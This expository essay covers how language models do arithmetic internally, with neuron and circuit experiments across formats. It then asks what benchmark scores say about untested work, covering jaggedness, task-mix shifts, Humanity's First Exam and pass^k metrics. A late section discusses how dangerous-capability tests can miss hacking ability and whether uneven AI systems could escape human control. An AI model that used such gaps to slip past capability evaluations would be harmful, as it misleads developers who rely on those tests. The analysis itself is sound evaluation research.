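Arithmetic makes a better test, because researchers can predict exactly which number an intervention should produce.

The standard way to add 36 and 59 on paper is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which makes 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different method, as Queloz and Beckmann (2026) recount in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. This method needs no carrying, and it gives the right answer even if the estimate is off by as much as four.

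Llama 3.1 8B has a similar division of labour, which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced to individual neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. (A neuron here is a small unit in a layer that responds to a pattern in the activations and adds something to them.) The model represents a sum as positions on several circles, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. On the circle with ten steps, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 is six steps round, at 216 degrees, and 59 is nine steps round, at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives

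$$216^\circ+324^\circ=540^\circ=360^\circ+180^\circ,$$

which is one full turn and five steps, so the sum ends in 5. The circle with 100 steps gives the overall size. But 94, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so the smaller circles help to tell neighbouring numbers apart. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for the two-step circle, which separates odd numbers from even ones, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

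#### Months on a decimal adder

Llama works out dates with the same mechanism it uses to add plain numbers. When asked what month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer that do most of that layer's adding for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. When the researchers kept those neurons and switched off all the others in the layer, accuracy was 86%.

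Probes can also find a structure that the model doesn't use for the task. They show that Llama arranges the months in a circle of 12, which would be ideal for adding months. But in the layer where the addition happens, probes couldn't find that circle at the position where the answer forms. It appeared there only several layers later.

The interventions gave the predicted results. Copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February. Copying them from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. (Sums of months never reach 100, so the model may not bother to represent the hundreds.)

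Feucht and colleagues then tried questions that Llama got wrong, such as which month comes 20 months after October. In 63% of these interventions, the copied activations produced the correct sum, which is 30 in this example because October is month 10. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, June. At least for these questions, a wrong answer doesn't mean that the model lacks a general method for adding.

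#### One procedure or a bag of tricks

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a general procedure. An earlier account describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a narrow pattern, such as a sum within a certain range. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in various models, and presents them as evidence of a more structured process.

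The two descriptions are compatible. A neuron that responds when a sum is one more than a multiple of five is a narrow trick by itself, but together with neurons for the other circles it is part of a method that works for any sum in the range. The question of notation depends more on whether the model uses the same neurons when the problem is written differently.

### The same sum in symbols, code and words

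In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared how three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters process symbolic sums, Python code and word problems. They ranked neurons by their effect on the answer in each format and found a small set that ranked highly in all three formats.

They then looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, this fixed more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons fixed almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use one circuit, a group of parts that carry out a task together, and that failures occur when the circuit is in the wrong state.

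But the copied activations may already have contained the answer. They came from layer 16 onwards, at the last position before the answer, and probes could read the answer there from layer 19. Moving a finished answer from one prompt to another would fix the failure however the model had calculated it. The experiment shows that the late layers handle answers in much the same way in all three formats, but it is weaker evidence about the steps that lead to the answer.

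The three formats also differed less than they could have, because each number was a single token for these models and probably looked the same in all of them.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, changed the numbers themselves. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same 2,000 sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models had one example to follow and no chance to write out working. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

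De Varda and colleagues compared sums such as 44 + 22 with the matching subtraction, 44 − 22, to estimate which neurons were responsible for the different answers. They kept the top 1% of neurons for each format. On average, about a quarter of the neurons for English words were also in the set for digits, compared with about one in seven for Spanish and one in eight for Italian. By chance, the overlap would be one in a hundred. Models with more overlap between digits and English also did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75.

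Results for single problems suggest that the gap comes more from failing to read number words than from being unable to add. When the neurons for digits played almost no part in a sum written in words, the model nearly always got it wrong. If it had a separate procedure that worked for number words, it should sometimes have succeeded without those neurons. These models seem to have one usable procedure for addition, which number words often fail to activate.

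One reason for caution is that the model still often failed when the digit neurons did take part. Its uncertainty about its first answer token predicted success about as well as these neurons did in English, and better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues, like Naganna and colleagues, also looked only at the last position before the answer, where some neurons may just be outputting a result.

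The amount of overlap is also hard to interpret. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment on GPT-2 in which 20 searches, each steered away from connections found earlier, turned up several largely different circuits for the same task. If one task in one format can have several circuits, low overlap between two formats doesn't prove that the model needs a different method for each.

### Representations that change during the working

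A model that can write out its working can easily get around the wording of "forty-four plus twenty-two" by rewriting it as 44 + 22. Most of these experiments rule that out by studying only the next token. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) instead followed the reasoning model QwQ-32B through thousands of tokens of working.

The task was to rearrange four blocks using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. In a disguised version, these actions were renamed attack, succumb, overcome and feast. The conditions for each action were renamed too. For example, the model could pick up a block only if the block had nothing on top of it, the block was on the table and the hand was empty. In the disguised version, these conditions were called "province", "planet" and "harmony". QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the disguised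 ones.

Kharlapenko and colleagues made 14 more sets of names for the actions. QwQ did worst, at 5%, with plant, harvest, nurture and prune, which suggest a different activity with its own logic. It reached 47% with illuminate, silence, distill and divest, which are less connected. This fits the view that familiar meanings interfere. But QwQ solved only 29% with invented words such as "grample", so much of the difficulty must have another cause, and one likely cause is having to learn the actions from abstract rules alone.

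As QwQ worked, its activations for the disguised actions changed. The activations for "attack" became more like those for "illuminate", another disguised name for "pick up", and less like those for the other actions. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, and an average attempt took about 16,000. By then the model represented an action more by what it does in the puzzle than by its name.

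To test whether this helps, Kharlapenko and colleagues took the later activations from 40 solved puzzles and added them to an early part of the working on 100 other puzzles. Wherever an action or condition appeared between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they mixed two parts of the existing activations with one part of the later ones. On the original disguise, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 44%. Activations averaged over all the sets of names worked at least as well on that disguise as those from its own set, which suggests that they carry something general about each action.

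That was the best case, and across 14 sets of names the average gain in the settings that worked was only 1.4 to 1.8 points. The p-values for those settings were between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of settings tested. Random noise in the early layers also raised accuracy, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings of the names. In layer 20, the later activations helped but random noise didn't, which is better evidence that the content of the activations matters.

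Reasoning training doesn't seem to create this ability to adapt. When Kharlapenko and colleagues fed QwQ's written reasoning to the base model it was built from, the base model's activations changed in nearly the same way, only a little more slowly. QwQ adds reasoning long enough for the change to happen. This could explain why o1 handled rare versions of a task well but used more tokens on them.

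Even so, QwQ failed about two-thirds of the puzzles in the original disguise, though it almost always solved the ordinary ones. Its activations for "attack" had come to resemble those for "pick up" in the ordinary puzzles, but representing the actions similarly was evidently not enough to produce a correct plan.

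## What test scores say about untested tasks

QwQ-32B solved 96% of ordinary block puzzles but 35% of disguised ones. Someone who saw only the first score would expect too much of the model on disguised puzzles, and someone who saw only the second might conclude that it can't plan. Such mistakes are easy to make because nobody can test a model on every task it will be given.

### Two inferences from a score

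The first inference goes from a high score to reliable work:

1. The model answered 95% of a test's questions correctly on a single attempt.
2. Its real tasks resemble the test questions and come in the same proportions.
3. If it has solved a task once, it will go on solving that task and close variants of it.
4. So it will get about 95% of its real work right, and people can rely on it for any task it has passed.

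Premises 1 and 2 support the forecast of 95%. The claim about relying on the model needs premise 3 as well.

The second inference goes from a low score to a missing ability:

1. The model failed a test of some ability.
2. A model with that ability would have passed.
3. So the model lacks the ability.

The logic is fine, so everything depends on premise 2.

Both inferences are risky because a model may not be equally good at related tasks, or at the same task worded differently. This unevenness is commonly called "jagged intelligence". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, trace the idea to Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that AI systems could have superhuman skill at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. They credit Dell'Acqua and colleagues with describing this unevenness as "jaggedness" in a 2023 study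 of office workers, in which the difficulty of a task for people did not predict whether AI could do it. Morris and colleagues define jaggedness relative to people, whose abilities are also uneven. They count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the usual human pattern, even if it is better or worse than people overall.

A model's abilities seem jagged partly because observers are used to judging people. If a colleague can solve differential equations, it is safe to assume that she can count the mugs on a table. When a model can solve the equations, we still need separate evidence that it can count.

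### When the mix of tasks changes

Suppose a test consists mostly of equations, with some word problems and questions about diagrams. A model gets 2% of the equations wrong, 5% of the word problems and 40% of the diagram questions. An engineering office then buys the model mainly to read diagrams.

| Family | Error rate | Share of the test | Errors per 100 test questions | Share of the office's work | Errors per 100 office tasks |
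|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equations | 2% | 60% | 1.20 | 20% | 0.40 |
| word problems | 5% | 35% | 1.75 | 20% | 1.00 |
| diagrams | 40% | 5% | 2.00 | 60% | 24.00 |
| Total | | 100% | 4.95 | 100% | 25.40 |

The model makes five times as many errors in the office as on the test, although it is exactly as good at each family as before. Write e<sub>i</sub> for the error rate in family i, b<sub>i</sub> for the family's share of the benchmark and w<sub>i</sub> for its share of the work. The difference between the two totals is

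$$\sum_i w_ie_i-\sum_i b_ie_i=\sum_i (w_i-b_i)\,e_i.$$

The changes in share always add up to zero, so if every family had the same error rate, the right-hand side would be zero and the mix of tasks wouldn't matter. The more the error rates differ, the more harm a change of mix can do.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) builds an economic model of AI adoption around this effect. In the model, an organisation loses more than it would expect from the benchmark exactly when the tasks it most often gives the system are the ones the system handles worst. Gans stresses that this gap is predictable, not random, so an organisation can estimate it by checking its own mix of tasks before committing to a system.

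The same arithmetic affects which weaknesses are worth fixing. A developer would raise its test score more by eliminating every error on equations (1.2 points) than by halving the errors on diagrams (1 point). For the engineering office, the first improvement is worth 0.4 points and the second 12. Gans notes more generally that a public benchmark can hide the value of a targeted fix, and recommends that providers publish scores by category so that buyers can reweight them.

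That is good advice, but reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty in small categories, so a benchmark that is accurate overall may be almost useless to someone who cares about only one of them. If the test has 200 questions, only ten are about diagrams, and the model got four of those wrong. The standard error of that 40% is about 15 points. Diagrams make up 60% of the office's work, so they add about nine points of uncertainty to the estimate of 25.4%, and the true figure could easily be 10% or 40%.

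Reweighting also can't help with a family of problems that the test leaves out. Suppose a tenth of a buyer's work comes from a new family, and the rest matches the test, on which the model's error rate is 5%. The buyer's overall error rate could then be anywhere from 4.5%, if the model is perfect at the new family, to 14.5%, if it always fails. To narrow that range, the buyer needs either to test the new family or to have a good reason to think it resembles one already tested. The families' names are poor evidence of resemblance, since training on algebra improved one model's geometry more than training on geometry did.

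### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind published a test on 24 November 2026 that bears on premise 3, the assumption that a model which solves a task once will keep solving it. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a collection of 544 elementary questions, some with pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

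The questions come in 136 families of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Under a measure called family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers in a row.

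The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

The measure is strict. Faisal reports that the testers took six answers to each question, which makes 24 for a family. If the score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from each six are all correct, as in the usual pass^k formula, then a single mistake among the 24 costs the model two-thirds of its credit for that family:

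$$\binom{5}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}=\frac{5}{15}=\frac13.$$

#### Errors that come in clusters

A drop from 97% to 86% is much smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 right in a row only 61% of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). GPT-6.2 Astra's single-attempt score was 97.8%, so by the same calculation it would get 16 right in a row about 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time.

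The models did better than this because their mistakes were concentrated. Astra got 2.2% of all answers wrong, and most of those errors must have come from about a tenth of the families or fewer. It was wrong at least a fifth of the time in those families and hardly ever in the rest.

This is useful to know because people can learn to avoid a weak spot and developers can work on it, which they couldn't do if mistakes were equally likely on every task. But it also means the single-attempt score of 97.8% describes few of the families well. It is too low for most of them and much too high for the rest.

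Many of the models' mistakes involve images. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks this down, with 31% of wrong answers coming from misjudged positions, directions or paths and 23% from miscounted objects. Rojas also reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Perception errors can happen only on those questions, so 58% of the exam produced at least 73% of the mistakes, and the error rate with images must be nearly twice the rate without them, or higher. Longer reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. An office that works only with text should therefore expect fewer failures than the overall score would imply, for the reason that Gans gives.

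#### How the questions were chosen

The exam can't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models sometimes fail. They started from silly mistakes that people shared on social media, then wrote new questions to test the same skills. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to get each original question wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also kept only questions with "shock value", where a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

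This could have a large effect. Suppose the team had written 1,000 families of easy questions and the five models made mistakes on only 100 of them. A new model might score 85.8% on those 100 and 100% on the other 900. Its score on all 1,000 would be 98.6%.

However, the filter was looser than it sounds. Five models with four attempts each make 20 attempts per question. If each attempt has an independent 97% chance of success, at least one of the 20 will fail 46% of the time, so a question that models nearly always get right could still pass the filter. The highest scorers are also newer than the five models on the panel, and an error by an older model from another company is weak evidence that the highest scorers would fail the same question.

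The comparison with people also needs care. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters got each original question right, and that their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%, lower than Astra's 97.8%. People would presumably also make mistakes in a run of 16 answers, especially if they got bored, and we can't tell from the 90.8% how those mistakes would cluster.

Premise 3 still doesn't hold. Models that solved every family at least once still failed some of them on other attempts, so a company that tried each task once would have missed many of these failures.

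### When a low score doesn't rule out an ability

The top five models in Humanity's First Exam scored 100% on the lenient measure, family pass@4, which gives credit for solving a family at least once. Their failures on the strict measure therefore didn't come from a complete lack of ability, though someone who saw only the failed attempts could have concluded that they did.

A model can also have an ability that a test's format keeps it from showing. Qwen3-32B solved 12.5% of circuit questions in signal traces and all of them as Boolean expressions. Codex proved no topology theorems in Lean, but always picked the right idea in topology when the question was multiple choice. (The second result doesn't show that it could have written an ordinary proof, only that its zero in Lean wasn't total ignorance.)

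This matters most when developers run a test to rule out a capability. Morris and colleagues note that leading laboratories use their safety frameworks to look for sharp rises in particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose a model fails a hacking test, and its developer concludes that it can't help a criminal break into a network. The developer is assuming that a model able to help would have passed the test with the same wording, tools and number of attempts.

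Even with the wording fixed, repeated failure is weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than people tend to expect. A model that fails 100 attempts in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a bigger worry for hacking, where an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, than for a laboratory procedure in which each failure might waste weeks.

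For a dangerous capability, one good answer may be enough, so the relevant score is pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) rather than pass^k (the chance that all k succeed), which suits customer service. A developer that reports only pass@1 hasn't settled whether the model has the capability.

A gap in one skill is also weak protection if a person can fill it. Consider an attack with four steps, at three of which the model succeeds 95% of the time and at the fourth only 10%. Alone, it would complete the attack about 9% of the time:

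$$0.95^3\times0.10\approx0.086.$$

With an accomplice who always manages the fourth step, the chance rises to 86%. In a related argument about risk, Morris and colleagues think a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control, since it depends on people to cover its weaknesses. They also warn that a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and little common sense could be easier to misuse and more prone to accidents.

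A low score is better evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers have tried several wordings, many attempts and the tools that an attacker would have. If the model fails a hacking test, testers can also give it a harmless control task with the same tools, instructions and length. If it fails that too, the format may be the obstacle. If it passes, it more likely failed the first test because of the hacking itself. Such tests can show that a dangerous ability is unlikely, which is all that most safety decisions need, but they can't cover every way of asking.

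### One general factor

Test scores are still useful for predicting performance outside the test, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single dimension captured most of the differences between dozens of language models on standard benchmarks. A buyer who knows that one model is much better than another at mathematics, coding and science has good reason to expect it to be better at law too.

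Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for such correlations. In the simplest version, each model m has a single general ability g<sub>m</sub>, and its score on test j is

$$s_{mj}=a_j+\lambda_j g_m+u_{mj}.$$

Here a<sub>j</sub> is the average score on test j, and the loading λ<sub>j</sub> is how strongly scores on that test depend on general ability. The term u<sub>mj</sub> is the rest of the score, including the effects of luck and special strengths.

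Suppose the scores on every test are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and two tests each have a loading of 0.9 on general ability. If the parts of the scores that general ability doesn't explain are uncorrelated, the correlation between the tests is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. General ability also accounts for 81% of the variance on each test, which most people would call a very strong general factor.

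A strong common factor is compatible with very large gaps between problem families, because factor analysis explains differences between models. Differences between tests go into the averages a<sub>j</sub>, which the method sets aside at the start. Suppose three models score 80%, 88% and 96% in algebra and 10%, 20% and 30% in topology. The correlation between the two subjects is 1, so one number ranks the models in both, yet every model scores at least 66 points lower in topology.

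Forecasts based on general ability can have large errors even when it explains most of the variance in models' scores. If it explains 81%, the standard deviation of the remaining variation is √0.19, or about 0.44, times that of the scores. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a forecast would typically be off by nearly nine points, and by more than 17 about one time in 20.

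The general factor also predicts less when the models being compared are similar. A sample that runs from tiny old models to the latest ones contains huge differences in general ability, and these dominate the correlations. Suppose a buyer considers only leading models, and their general ability varies a third as much. Its share of the variance falls to

$$\frac{0.81/9}{0.81/9+0.19}=\frac{0.09}{0.28}\approx32\%.$$

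The general factor that easily separates a weak model from a strong one may help little in choosing between two strong ones, which is the choice buyers usually face.

To forecast a model's score on a test from g, we need the test's values of a and λ, which come from other models' results on that test. If no model has taken the test, those values are unknown. We can still predict from g that a stronger model will probably beat a weaker one, but not whether the stronger one will score 90% or 9%.

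#### Reporting the spread as well as the average

Since an average hides unevenness, Morris and colleagues propose publishing a measure of spread next to it. They first convert a model's score x on each task into the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

$$z=\frac{x-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}.$$

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks. It is zero for a model that is equally far above or below people on every task. Z-scores beyond 3 in either direction are cut off so that one superhuman skill can't dominate the index.

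Their worked example uses two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | z in mathematics | z in visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both, and it improved more where the older one was weak, so its scores are more even. Part of this change is due to the tests' upper limits. The AIME has 15 questions, and human contestants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25, and a perfect score would have raised its z-score only to 2.50. It had almost no room left to improve in mathematics, so the gap was likely to shrink whatever happened to its underlying abilities. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because human scores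 on the visual puzzles vary more relative to the distance between the average and the maximum.

Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method. An index built on dozens of harder tests would be more informative, but it would still depend on which tasks were included. For example, adding a few more tests of counting objects in pictures could make any model look more jagged.

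Their safety advice sensibly accounts for both the general factor and unevenness. They think dangerous abilities become more likely to appear as a model's overall level rises, because a complex attack needs several skills at once, so the average is a useful warning. They also caution that anyone who tracks only the average could miss a sudden rise in one skill. The average is useful for deciding when to run more dangerous-capability tests, but it can't replace them. They acknowledge that unevenness may be temporary if advanced systems learn to find and repair their own weaknesses.

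### Checking the scores against real work

Real work is the obvious test of these inferences because it includes tasks that no benchmark designer chose. Companies have begun to publish results from such work, though they measure success in their own ways.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up AI research and where their performance remains uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The success rate on the shorter tasks would therefore overestimate how often agents complete the longer ones.

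Both success rates had risen sharply since March, from 23% and 13%. The models surely improved in those seven months, but The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. If a team delegates only two kinds of task, with fixed success rates of 70% and 20%, and the easier kind grows from 6% of its requests to 52%, its overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any change in the model. OpenAI's tasks are more varied, so this example can't show how much of the real rise came from delegation, but comparing success rates for the same kinds of task in both months would.

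People who work with the agents can get more done with an uneven model once they learn where it fails and what to delegate. This doesn't make the model more capable, and it wouldn't help a new user who hasn't learned the same lessons.

A success rate on delegated tasks also doesn't measure everything researchers want from a colleague. Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's report still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". Agents may improve quickly at tasks with a clear goal without improving as much at deciding what is worth doing. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but The Rundown AI cautions that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.
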